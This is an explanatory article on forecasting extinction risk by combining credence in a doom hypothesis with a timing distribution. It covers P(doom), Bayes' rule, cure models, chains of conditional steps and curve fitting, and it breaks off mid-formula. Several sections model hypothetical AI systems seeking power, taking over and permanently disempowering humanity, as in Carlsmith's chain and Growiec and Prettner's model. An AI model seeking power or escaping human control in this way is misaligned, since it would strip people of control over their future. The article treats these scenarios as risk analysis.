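# Combining the Probability of a Doom Hypothesis with the Timing It Implies

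## The two uncertainties in an extinction forecast

An extinction forecast is an estimate of how likely humanity is to die out by a given date. Anyone who makes one has to judge whether a danger will end the species and, if so, when. People have made such forecasts about nuclear war, asteroid impacts, pandemics and, more recently, artificial intelligence, often giving only a single percentage.

Suppose a friend asks Ana and Ben how likely human extinction is, and both answer "10%". Ana means the probability that it ever happens, while Ben means the probability that it happens within ten years. If Ana spreads her 10% evenly over the next century, she gives the coming decade only 1%, a tenth of Ben's figure. Ben probably does not think the danger ends after ten years. If he puts another 10% on the following decade, his probability of extinction at any date is at least 20%, or at least twice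 Ana's. An extinction probability is therefore incomplete unless the speaker says what period it covers, even if that period is all of the future.

### "P(doom)"

The same confusion occurs in real discussions of AI, where "P(doom)" is the usual shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The programmer Tim Tyler was apparently the first to use the term, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. Tyler was asking why people had so consistently overestimated it. The term stayed mostly among the forum's readers and AI researchers until 2023, when the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and warnings from well-known computer scientists brought it to a wide audience.

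*Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists some of the things people mean by the term: that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of thinking). According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means that AI kills us at any point in the indefinite future. Fridman's figure in 2025 was about 10%. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic gave a figure above 10% for the next decade. The two figures are similar but cover different periods, much as in the example of Ana and Ben. Journalists sometimes add a deadline when they explain the term. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, for example, says the killing happens "in the coming decades".

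To compare a probability of doom that assumes AGI arrives with unconditional estimates, a forecaster must first multiply it by the probability that AGI arrives. For example, someone who gives doom a 50% chance if AGI arrives, and gives AGI a 60% chance of ever arriving, gives doom by that route a 30% chance overall.

King wants people to drop the term and describe the event they have in mind. Defenders of the term answer that even a vague number can be informative. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, Tegmark's figure was above 90% and Ball's was below 0.1%, and it is hard to think of two definitions that would explain that gap. But different definitions could easily explain all of a smaller gap, such as 10% against 20%.

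"Doom" is ambiguous too. A commenter under King's post quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". That covers extinction, but also permanent disempowerment, in which people live on but never regain control over their future. A second commenter imagines one person reporting 90% and another 5%, although both expect disempowerment and neither is especially worried that AI will kill everyone. Their numbers differ because only the first person counted disempowerment as doom. Conversely, a writer in the forum discussion *Taboo P(doom)* points out that two people can share a number while one fears that AI will kill everybody and the other fears a slow loss of control in which nobody dies and many live well.

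Estimates in the academic literature also concern different outcomes. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Some concern extinction, some concern the collapse of civilisation, and some leave the severity open. Because extinction is a kind of existential catastrophe, nobody can consistently give it a higher probability than existential catastrophe by the same date.

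### The parts of a forecast

A *doom hypothesis*, H, is a claim that some danger will cause human extinction, or another named existential catastrophe, unless something outside the hypothesis stops it. For example, a different disaster might come first, or people might take precautions that the hypothesis doesn't include. "An engineered pandemic will wipe out humanity" is a doom hypothesis. A person's *credence* in H, p, is the probability they assign to it.

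The *timing distribution*, F(t), is the probability that the catastrophe has happened by time t, given that H is true. The *survival function*, S(t) = 1 − F(t), is the probability that it has not happened by time t. Both assume H is true, so neither depends on how likely H is.

The credence p and the timing F(t) together give the *dated forecast*, G(t), which is the overall probability of catastrophe by time t. In the simplest case, the catastrophe eventually happens if H is true and never happens if H is false. Then G(t) = p × F(t), and the *never share*, the probability that the catastrophe never happens, is 1 − p.

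As an example, take a credence of 50% and dates that spread evenly over 20 years. Each year then holds one twentieth of the timing distribution, so F(t) = t/20 until year 20. As judged today:

| Years from now | F(t) | S(t) | G(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 25% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 15 | 75% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 20 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The dated forecast stops rising at 50%, and the other 50% is the never share. The *long-run risk*, the probability as judged now that the catastrophe ever happens, is 50%. The *near-term risk*, the probability as judged now that it happens in the next year, is 50% × 5% = 2.5%. Someone with these views could truthfully answer the friend's question with "2.5%", "25%" or "50%", depending on the deadline.

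The *hazard* is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose H is certainly true. In the first year the hazard is 1 in 20. If ten years pass without the catastrophe, only ten equally likely years remain, so the hazard in year eleven is 1 in 10. In year twenty it is 100%. An even spread of dates therefore produces a rising hazard, and a constant hazard would need more of the probability in the early years. In continuous time the hazard is f(t)/S(t), where f(t) is the rate at which F(t) is growing. In the example, this equals 1/(20 − t). Actuaries use the same quantity for human lives and call it the force of mortality.

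These hazards are conditional on H, so someone who is unsure of H also has to keep reassessing its probability as evidence comes in.

### What kind of probability this is

Beard and colleagues distinguish two ways of understanding a probability. On the frequentist view, it reflects how often something has happened in repeated trials or past observations. On the Bayesian view, it is a person's degree of belief, which they start with and give reasons for, then revise as they get new information. The probability of a doom hypothesis has to be a degree of belief, because there are no past human extinctions to count.

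Other one-off events raise the same difficulty. Air France flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard, and two years of searching failed to find the wreck. Stone, Keller and colleagues mapped the probability of each location for the French investigators, as they describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014). They could not repeat the crash to see how often the aircraft fell in each place, so they combined three accounts of where it might lie. The first spread the probability evenly over a circle of 40 nautical miles around the last known position, the second used data from nine earlier accidents, and the third traced the drift of recovered bodies backwards. After talking to the investigators, they used their judgement to weight the accounts at 35%, 35% and 30%. They then revised the map to allow for the places that earlier searches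 had covered, and the next search found the wreck within a week.

One success shows that probabilities of this kind can guide action and be tested, but it does not show that the weights were right. Stone and colleagues later thought they should have handled the drift evidence differently. Extinction forecasts are harder to test because nobody would be left to check the ones that came true.

Frequencies can still help form a credence. Researchers can estimate how often large asteroids strike, for instance, and start from that rate. But a calculation that begins with data can depend heavily on judgement. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the risk that laboratory work on influenza will cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

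### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a degree of belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a credence of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The *Bayes factor* here is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

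Suppose you think there is a 25% chance that your flatmate is home, and then you see from the street that the hall light is on. The light is on 80% of the time when your flatmate is in and 20% of the time when your flatmate is out, since people sometimes forget to turn it off. The Bayes factor is 80/20 = 4, which raises the odds that your flatmate is in from 1:3 to 4:3, a probability of 4/7, or about 57%. If the light had been off, the Bayes factor would have been 20/80 = 1/4, the odds 1:12, and the probability about 8%. Not seeing something is also evidence if one hypothesis made seeing it more likely than the other did.

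Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds in the same way. If your flatmate's bicycle is by the door, which is three times as likely when they are in as when they are out, the odds rise from 4:3 to 12:3, a probability of 80%. This works only if the light and the bicycle are separate pieces of evidence. If your flatmate always switches on the light to park the bicycle, multiplying by both factors counts much of the same evidence twice.

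The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of H given evidence E is P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E). The probability that H is false given E has the same form and the same denominator. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E) and leaves the odds form. This is convenient because P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, is often the hardest part to estimate.

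### Where the problem has come up before

Several fields dealt with this kind of uncertainty before anyone wrote about P(doom). The closest in subject is the work on the doomsday argument by Brandon Carter, Richard Gott, John Leslie and others. One version assumes that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in humanity's whole existence, past and future, which gives a 2.5% chance that it falls in the last fortieth. If it does, a species about 200,000 years old has less than 200,000/39 years left, or about 5,100. Beard and colleagues report an estimate of this size, a chance of less than 2.5% that humanity fails to last another 5,100 years, alongside another author's estimate of a 20% chance that it does not survive the next century. Spread evenly, the 2.5% comes to about 0.05% per century, roughly 1/400 of the other estimate. Beard and colleagues attribute such differences partly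 to what each author assumes about how the risk is distributed over time.

Search theory, the mathematics used in the hunt for the Air France wreck, assigns probabilities to places, much as a doom forecaster assigns them to dates. But the wreck was certainly somewhere, while a catastrophe may never happen. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) studied similar problems, such as looking through a desk for a letter that may not be in it, or waiting late at night for a bus that may have stopped running.

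Medical statisticians have the most developed version. After treatment for cancer, some patients relapse sooner or later and others never do. Models that separate the two groups go back to papers by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952, and statisticians call them cure models. Sanyal (2026), in *Competing-Risk Cure Models*, reviews their more recent descendants. The "incidence" part of such a model covers whether the event can happen to a patient, and the "latency" part covers when it happens if it can. These correspond to credence and timing distribution. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, give the basic formula, which in words is:

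probability of no event by time t = cured share + (1 − cured share) × survival function of the uncured

With a cured share of 50% and the 20-year example, the probability of no event by year five is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 87.5%, which leaves the 12.5% probability of an event shown in the table. The cured share corresponds to the never share, but in medicine it is a fraction of many patients, while the never share expresses somebody's uncertainty about a single humanity.

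Putter and Andersen are sceptical of cure models even in medicine, and two of their reasons also apply to extinction forecasts. The first is that a flat stretch in the data can be mistaken for evidence that some cases will never have the event. They simulated 5,000 cases with a hazard that rose and fell in waves. Everyone would eventually have the event, so the true cured fraction was zero. When observation ended during the first lull, the standard tests indicated a cured group, and the model estimated it at about 55% of cases. When observation ended during the second lull, the estimate was about 25%.

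Their other objection is that something else may happen first. Among 1,406 leukaemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants, a cure model estimated the chance of being cured of relapse at 87% for those over 30 and 84% for the younger ones. The difference was within the margin of error, and the older patients were not safer, because they were much more likely to die in remission before they could relapse. Similarly, a doom hypothesis about nuclear war can fail to come true because a pandemic has already killed everyone, so the never share for a single danger may be larger than humanity's chance of surviving.

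## Joining the hypothesis and its dates in one forecast

A dated forecast starts with an event defined precisely enough that people could agree on when it happened. Even "human extinction" is somewhat ambiguous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the disappearance of the last human from the point at which the survivors can no longer reproduce, and decades could separate the two. Permanent disempowerment is harder to date, because people might lose control gradually and would not know at the time whether they could regain it.

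The forecaster then decides what to expect if the doom hypothesis is false. In the simplest case, the event never happens. The forecaster next settles on p and F(t) and multiplies them to get G(t) = p × F(t).

Suppose Clara is considering the hypothesis that an engineered pandemic will wipe out humanity, and her credence is 12%. If the hypothesis is true, she thinks there is a 40% chance that the last human has died by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2100, and she is certain it will have happened by 2200. How to choose such a curve is a separate question, but once she has one the forecast follows:

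| By the end of | F(t) | G(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 40% | 4.8% |
| 2100 | 75% | 9% |
| 2200 | 100% | 12% |
| 2300 | 100% | 12% |

The forecast levels off at 12%, Clara's credence in the hypothesis. If she came to think that the pandemic would strike sooner, but was no more likely to happen overall, she would raise her figures for 2050 and 2100 and keep the 12% unchanged.

The formula also works backwards as a check. Someone who gives this kind of extinction a 12% chance of ever happening and a 10% chance of happening by 2050 has in effect set F(2050) at 10/12, or about 83%. If that seems too high, at least one of the two numbers has to change.

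Humanity might also die out from some other cause even if Clara's hypothesis is false. Call the probability of that by time t the background risk, B(t). The forecast for extinction from any cause is then:

G(t) = p × F(t) + (1 − p) × B(t)

If Clara puts the background risk at 2% by 2100, her forecast for that year rises from 9% to 9% + 88% × 2%, or about 10.8%. Strictly, F(t) should now cover other causes too, since a different disaster could come first even if the pandemic hypothesis is true. With a background risk, the forecast keeps rising past p for as long as other dangers remain.

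### Counting the timing twice

An easy mistake is to treat a probability that already has a deadline as if it were p. Clara's 9% "by 2100", for example, is 12% × 75%. If a colleague wants her risk by 2050 and multiplies the 9% by her 40% for that year, the result is 3.6% instead of the correct 4.8%, because the 9% already includes the timing factor for 2100. To change the deadline, you divide by the old timing factor and multiply by the new one: 9% × 40% / 75% = 4.8%.

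When people count a factor twice in AI forecasts, it is often the probability that the technology arrives. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised April 2026), Growiec and Prettner distinguish p(doom), which they say typically means the probability of human extinction this century, from the probability of extinction given the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Only the second should be multiplied by the probability of arrival.

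They report, for example, that in March 2026 users of the prediction website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. That 3% already allows for the possibility that transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2100, so a reader who gives its arrival a 70% chance would count that possibility twice by multiplying the two figures to get 2.1%. If the Metaculus users also put arrival at 70%, their estimate of the risk given arrival would be 3% / 70%, or about 4.3%.

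### When the danger depends on the date

Clara could revise her dates without changing her credence. Forecasters often can't do this for a new technology, because it may be more dangerous if it arrives before people have learned to handle it. They then need a separate estimate of the danger for each period in which it might arrive. In the table below, "danger" means the probability that the technology ever causes the catastrophe, given that it arrives in that period.

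| Arrival | Probability | Danger | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| 2031–2050 | 40% | 15% | 6% |
| After 2050 | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Never | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 15.5% |

Suppose 2030 ends and the technology has not arrived. The first row no longer applies. The remaining rows held 70% of the probability, so the risk is now (6% + 0.5%) / 70%, or 9.3%.

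A second forecaster has the same arrival dates but thinks the danger is the same whenever the technology comes. To reach the same total risk of 15.5%, this forecaster must put the danger at 15.5% / 80%, or 19.4%. If 2030 passes without the technology arriving, the probability that it ever arrives is 50% / 70%, or 71%, and the risk is 71% × 19.4%, or 13.8%. Although the two forecasters started with the same long-run risk and arrival dates, the second's risk is now 1.5 times the first's. The second's risk fell only because the technology has become less likely to arrive at all, while the first's also fell because the most dangerous dates have passed.

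The first forecast can still take the form p × F(t), with p = 15.5%, but F(t) must then describe the dates of the dangerous arrivals. Arrivals by 2030 account for 58% (9/15.5) of the total risk but only 37.5% (30/80) of all arrivals. If catastrophe follows at once, the correct forecast for 2030 is therefore 9%, while using the dates of all arrivals would give 5.8% (15.5% × 37.5%).

Multiplying averages causes a similar error. Suppose you think AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, the technology has a 90% chance of arriving by 2050 and a danger of 40%. If it is slow, the chances are 30% and 10%. The average chance of arrival is 60% and the average danger is 25%, which multiply to 15%. But the risk is 36% in the fast case and 3% in the slow one, and the average of those is 19.5%. The 15% is too low because high danger and early arrival go together. (In general, the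 average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which here is 4.5 percentage points.)

The multiplication would have worked if the second number had been the danger given arrival by 2050. Arrival by then is evidence that progress was fast, and it raises the probability of the fast case from 50% to 75%. The danger given arrival is therefore 75% × 40% + 25% × 10%, or 32.5%. Multiplying that by the 60% probability of arrival by 2050 gives 19.5%.

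How much the danger depends on the date is a matter of judgement, and some people think the effect is modest. One forecaster in the online *Forecasting thread*, writing before 2025, put the danger from AGI at 65% if it arrived before 2025, 60% for 2025–2030 and 55% for 2030–2040. The forecaster expected less danger later because safety research would have more time to grow and more warning incidents would probably occur first. However, the developers leading the field at a later date might care less about safety and be harder to coordinate. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) lists higher takeover risk among the reasons people give for concentrating on early arrival, and treats it as an important one.

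The danger column does not show the effect of a delay. A technology might arrive late because it was hard to build, because of a war, or because governments held it back while researchers made it safer, and the danger could differ in each case. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) criticizes most earlier work for treating the arrival date as fixed and only trying to predict it. Working out which date would be safest requires knowing what a deliberate delay would change and how much risk from other sources would build up in the meantime.

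### The lag between arrival and catastrophe

A technology may arrive years before the catastrophe it causes. If any catastrophe in the example above comes exactly ten years after arrival, the long-run risk is still 15.5%, but the 9% from the first row now applies to catastrophe by 2040 instead of 2030, and the 6% from the second row is added by 2060. If the lag is uncertain, each arrival period contributes the probability of arrival in that period, times the danger, times the probability that a catastrophe from that arrival has happened by time t. G(t) is the sum of these contributions.

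The lag also affects how much the risk falls if there is no catastrophe by the end of 2030. If catastrophe follows arrival at once, and all you know is that none has happened by then, the risk falls to 6.5% / 91%, or 7.1%. This is lower than the 9.3% for no arrival, because the technology may already have arrived and proved harmless. With a ten-year lag, the lack of a catastrophe by then is not evidence either way, and the risk stays at 15.5%.

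Growiec and Prettner give reasons why the lag might be long. An AI that had taken over society's main decisions could benefit people at first, then harm them through side effects that build up slowly, such as a pollutant whose dangers emerge only later. Growiec and Prettner measure survival from the moment of takeover, so a forecast for a calendar year has to combine their survival curve with a distribution for when the takeover happens.

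### Forecasts built from chains of steps

Many published forecasts estimate the probability of doom by splitting the story into steps, giving each step a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and multiplying the probabilities. The steps don't have to be independent, as long as each probability really does assume that all the earlier steps have happened.

A well-known example is Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The AI systems in question outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would let them do. The steps were:

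| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some seek power in harmful ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
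| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%. He considered the numbers rough, and when he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

The 2070 deadline applies to the whole chain, so the 5% is a forecast for the period up to 2070, not a long-run risk. Carlsmith pointed out that a later date would raise it. The deadline also affects the later steps. If the systems first became feasible in 2068, the damage would have only two years to occur and grow into permanent disempowerment. The 65% and 40% in the fourth and fifth rows therefore have to average over early and late starts. Dividing out the first step gives 7.9% for someone who is sure the systems will be feasible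 by 2070, which still excludes any disempowerment after that date.

Growiec and Prettner have a shorter chain with two routes to doom. Transformative AI arrives within a chosen period with probability p₁, and takes over with probability p₂. Its goals are then misaligned, meaning incompatible with human flourishing, with probability p₃. If they are aligned at first, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI cannot correct them when circumstances change. In their model that also ends in extinction or permanent disempowerment, so:

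p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

Setting all four probabilities to 50% gives 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. Another of their illustrations has arrival certain, takeover at 30%, misalignment at 30% and failure to correct at 50%, which gives 19.5%. These are examples, not forecasts, but they show that nearly equal totals can reflect different assumptions about timing. In the first example, arrival by the deadline is only 50% likely, so a later deadline could raise the risk to as much as 37.5%. In the second, arrival is already certain, so a later deadline for it would not raise the risk.

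The chosen period in this formula applies to the arrival of AI. Growiec and Prettner add that a forecaster must also set a period within which the AI brings about the threat, but the formula has no separate factor for this. Doom by the second route is the most likely to come late. If the deadline for arrival is 2050, and half of the doom by the second route would come after 2100, the probability of doom by 2100 in the first example is 12.5% + 3.1%, or 15.6%.

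Informal chains of premises often put a deadline only on the first one. *The Basic Case for Doom* gives its first premise a 50% chance "in the next decade" and the next three 60%, 30% and 70%, with no dates, for a total of about 6%. That total is a forecast for the next decade only if the other three premises would also come true within the decade. It also leaves out the chance that the first premise comes true later, so it isn't an estimate of the long-run risk.

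Combining forecasts with different deadlines can make a large difference to the result. In Robins (2026), *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a chain that starts with AGI by about 2040 gives 42.22%. Robins averages this with a 0.88% estimate from superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions), giving theirs 60% of the weight, to get 17.42%. The superforecasters' figure covers events by 2050, so Robins's chain covers the same period only if catastrophe follows AGI within about a decade. If half of the catastrophes in the chain came after 2050, the combined figure would be about 9%. The superforecasters were also estimating a different event, AI killing at least 10% of humanity, which is more likely than extinction.

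### Whether long chains understate the risk

Multiplying many probabilities below 100% gives a small one. Five steps at 90% each come to 59%, and five steps at 80% each come to 33%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argues that people can make almost anything look improbable this way, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raises this objection to a chain of probabilities by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger gave a 90% chance that people build AI capable of seizing power, a 30% chance that ordinary training then fails to make it safe, a 30% chance that better safety methods also fail, a 40% chance that nobody shuts the AI down in time, and an 80% chance that it can defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%. Harms asked what period the first step covered, and the blogger replied that it ran until the very distant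 future. The 2.6% is therefore a long-run risk. The matching figure for 2070 would be even lower, which widens the gap with Carlsmith's 5% by that year.

Part of the objection is that people don't adjust enough for the earlier steps. In the example of fast and slow progress, a forecaster who forgot that arrival is evidence of fast progress would put the danger at 25% instead of the correct 32.5%. Such errors can build up over five or six steps. The blogger replied that each figure explicitly assumed the earlier safeguards had failed, and that even then survival seemed quite possible. Harms thinks that stating this assumption doesn't guarantee that the figures reflect it. It is hard to imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened, and to judge the next step as someone living there would.

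A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe, and there may be others. The blogger separately estimated an 8% chance of people using AI to cause a catastrophe, which would bring the total to about 10.6% if the two routes don't overlap. Carlsmith described the result of his own chain as a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that didn't fit all six steps. In Growiec and Prettner's example, leaving out the second route would lower the estimate from 19% to 12.5%.

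Yudkowsky's remaining complaint is that people avoid extreme probabilities, so each extra step lowers the answer. Carlsmith tested for this by compressing his argument into three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also reworded the steps as ways of avoiding catastrophe, and got about 95%. But he doubted that this proved much, since he was already used to thinking in the original six steps. A stricter test would give the long and short versions to different people.

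The same habit can also make the risk look too high. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, because they have no better estimate for a year like 2093. The resulting chance of doom is 63%. Humanity must survive every step in this chain, so cautious guesses push the risk up.

The blogger defends chains more broadly by arguing that people often make the opposite mistake and forget how many things must be true for a story to come true. Carlsmith likewise warns that a single overall guess can hide the steps it depends on. I think both are right that the objection is no reason to stop using chains. The multiplication is exact, and the errors come from poor conditional probabilities and missing routes to the outcome, which a forecaster can look for and correct.

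## Choosing the timing distribution

Most forecasters start with one or two dates and a rough idea of how the danger works, then use a standard shape to fill in the rest of the timing distribution, F(t).

### Common shapes

In this table, t is the number of years from now. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Shape | Formula | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread from year a to year b | F(t) = (t − a)/(b − a) | 1/(b − t), rising until the end |
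| Constant hazard (exponential) | F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) | λ throughout |
| Bell curve (normal) with centre μ and standard deviation σ | F(t) = Φ((t − μ)/σ) | Low at first, then rises without limit |
| k steps in turn (gamma), each with hazard r | f(t) = r^k × t^(k−1) × e^(−rt)/(k − 1)! | For two or more steps, zero at first, then rises towards r |

The last formula gives the rate at which F(t) grows. With two steps, F(t) = 1 − e^(−rt) × (1 + rt).

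An even spread suits a danger that will end at a known time. Suppose H is the hypothesis that a faulty missile-warning system will start a nuclear war that kills everyone within the 20 years before engineers replace it. If no year looks more dangerous than another, the probability under H is spread evenly over the 20 years, and the hazard rises as in the earlier 20-year example.

The end date needs its own justification because it determines how much probability each year gets. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, advises against spreading the probability evenly without that justification.

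A constant hazard suits a danger that can strike at any time and does not build up, such as a large asteroid. At 2% a year, the probability of catastrophe is 18% within ten years and reaches 50% after about 35. If a decade passes without catastrophe, the probability for the next ten years is still 18%.

A bell curve suits something with a schedule, where many small delays and gains add up around an expected date. If the centre is 30 years away and the standard deviation is 15.6 years, the hazard is about 5% a year at the centre and 11% a year two decades later. A rising hazard like this may be right for an overdue building project, but it is wrong for a goal of unknown difficulty. Davidson points out that if attempts to build AGI failed for 500 years, people should not grow ever more confident of success in the following year.

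A bell curve is also symmetrical, while forecasts for new technology often have a longer tail on the late side. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave 2060 as their central date for advanced AI, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve over the logarithm of the waiting time, can reproduce this longer late tail.

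A gamma distribution suits a catastrophe that requires several steps in sequence. For example, someone might have to design a lethal pathogen before anyone could release it. If each step has a hazard of 10% a year once it becomes possible, the hazard of the catastrophe starts at zero. It rises to 5% a year after ten years and 7.5% after 30, because it becomes more likely that only the release remains.

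Other dangers, such as a new technology that people gradually learn to handle, are worst at the beginning. A forecaster can model these with a Weibull distribution, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. The hazard falls over time if κ is below 1, stays constant if κ is 1, and rises if κ is above 1.

### Fitting a curve to stated points

Suppose Dora thinks that, if H is true, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe within 10 years and a 50% chance within 30. With an even spread, F(t) rises 40 percentage points in 20 years, or 2 points a year. Extending that line in both directions gives a window from year 5 to year 55.

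A constant hazard has only one number to adjust, so it usually cannot match two points. To reach 50% by year 30, the hazard must be ln 2/30, or 2.3% a year. But that gives 21% by year 10, about twice Dora's figure. She can match both points by adding a safe period at the start. Survival then has to fall from 90% to 50% between years 10 and 30, which takes a hazard of ln(0.9/0.5)/20, or 2.9% a year. For survival to be 90% at year 10, the safe period must last about 6.4 years.

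The 50% point of a bell curve is its centre, and the 10% point is 1.28 standard deviations below that. Dora's two points are 20 years apart, so the standard deviation is 20/1.28, or 15.6 years. Fitting a gamma curve usually requires a computer search, but a curve with two steps averaging 17.9 years each comes close to both of her points.

| Shape | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |
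|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread, years 5–55 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Constant hazard after 6.4 years | 10% | 33% | 50% | 72% | 94% |
| Bell curve | 10% | 26% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Two steps in turn | 11% | 31% | 50% | 77% | 98% |

The curves stay close together between Dora's two points, but by year 50 they range from 72% to 90%. For the coming year, the even spread and the delayed constant hazard give no risk, the two steps give 0.15%, and the bell curve gives about 0.4%.

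The bell curve also wrongly places 2.7% of its probability before today. Dora knows the catastrophe has not happened, so she has to cut that part off and rescale the rest. This lowers her ten-year figure to 7.5%, so she then has to adjust the centre and width to get back to 10%.

Researchers who survey experts also have to choose a timing distribution for each respondent. Teams surveying AI experts have fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Adamczewski instead used flexible curves that pass exactly through the answers, and found that the combined forecast changed only slightly. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* reports that, in this analysis, the median expert gave a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103.

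### Whether the points include the never share

Dora's figures assume that H is true. If they were overall probabilities, they would already account for the never share, and she would have to divide them by her credence in H before fitting F(t). With a credence of 60%, her 10% and 50% become 16.7% and 83.3%. An even spread through those points runs from year 5 to year 35, ending 20 years earlier than before. Anyone who skips this division and fits a curve that rises to 100% is assuming that the never share is zero.

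The wording of a question often shows whether people gave a date conditional on the event happening ("If this happens, when do you expect it?") or an overall probability ("How likely is this by 2050?"). When the wording is unclear, the forecaster can ask separately for the probability that the event never happens.

A summary can also turn dated forecasts into something closer to a timing distribution by leaving out people who think the event will never happen. Luke Muehlhauser described an example in *When Will AI Be Created?*, a 2013 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At a 2011 conference, researchers asked 35 participants for the years by which human-level AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. Five thought, with varying confidence, that it would never exist. The published medians of 2028, 2050 and 2150 came from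 the other 30. If those 30 gave an average chance of 50% by 2050 and the other five gave 0%, the average for all 35 would be 43%.

### Laplace's rule and the yearly coin

Sometimes a forecaster has no favoured date, only a record of years in which the event has not happened. Forecasters often then use a rule proposed by Pierre-Simon Laplace. Applied to years, the rule assumes that the event has the same unknown chance of happening each year, and that before the first year every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After n years without the event, the chance that it happens in the next year is 1/(n + 2), as if one year with the event and one year without it had occurred before counting began.

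Davidson applied the rule to AGI, starting from the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, which most people regard as the start of AI research. By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI. The rule therefore gives a 1/66 chance that AGI arrives in 2021 and about a 20% chance that it arrives in the 16 years from 2021 through 2036.

The problem is that, in 1956, the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, rising to 99% with monthly trials and falling to 83% with two-year trials. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) suggest a correction for applying the rule to time. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* attributes the rule's tendency to overestimate the chance of unprecedented events to the 50% starting figure.

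With very short trials, the rule gives anything that has lasted Y years an even chance of lasting another Y, as Gott's rule does. Davidson gives the example of someone who sees a month-old building and predicts that it will stand for about another month, ignoring the fact that most buildings last much longer.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used a similar model in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). Imagine that each year a coin toss decides whether AI arrives, and that nobody knows how biased the coin is. By 2012 there had been 56 years without human-level AI. The probability of such a run depends on the coin:

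| Chance of AI each year | Chance of 56 years without it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10^56 |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% |

The quiet years are strong evidence against the first two coins, but they barely help to choose between the others. A 1% coin implies an average wait of 100 years and a 0.0001% coin an average wait of a million years, yet the quiet years favour the slower coin by a Bayes factor of only about 1.8. A forecaster therefore has to rely almost entirely on other evidence to choose between them.

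### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's method brings in some of that other evidence. It keeps Laplace's assumption of a constant unknown chance, but lets the forecaster choose how likely the first trial was to succeed. After n failures, the chance for the next trial is:

1/(N + n/v)

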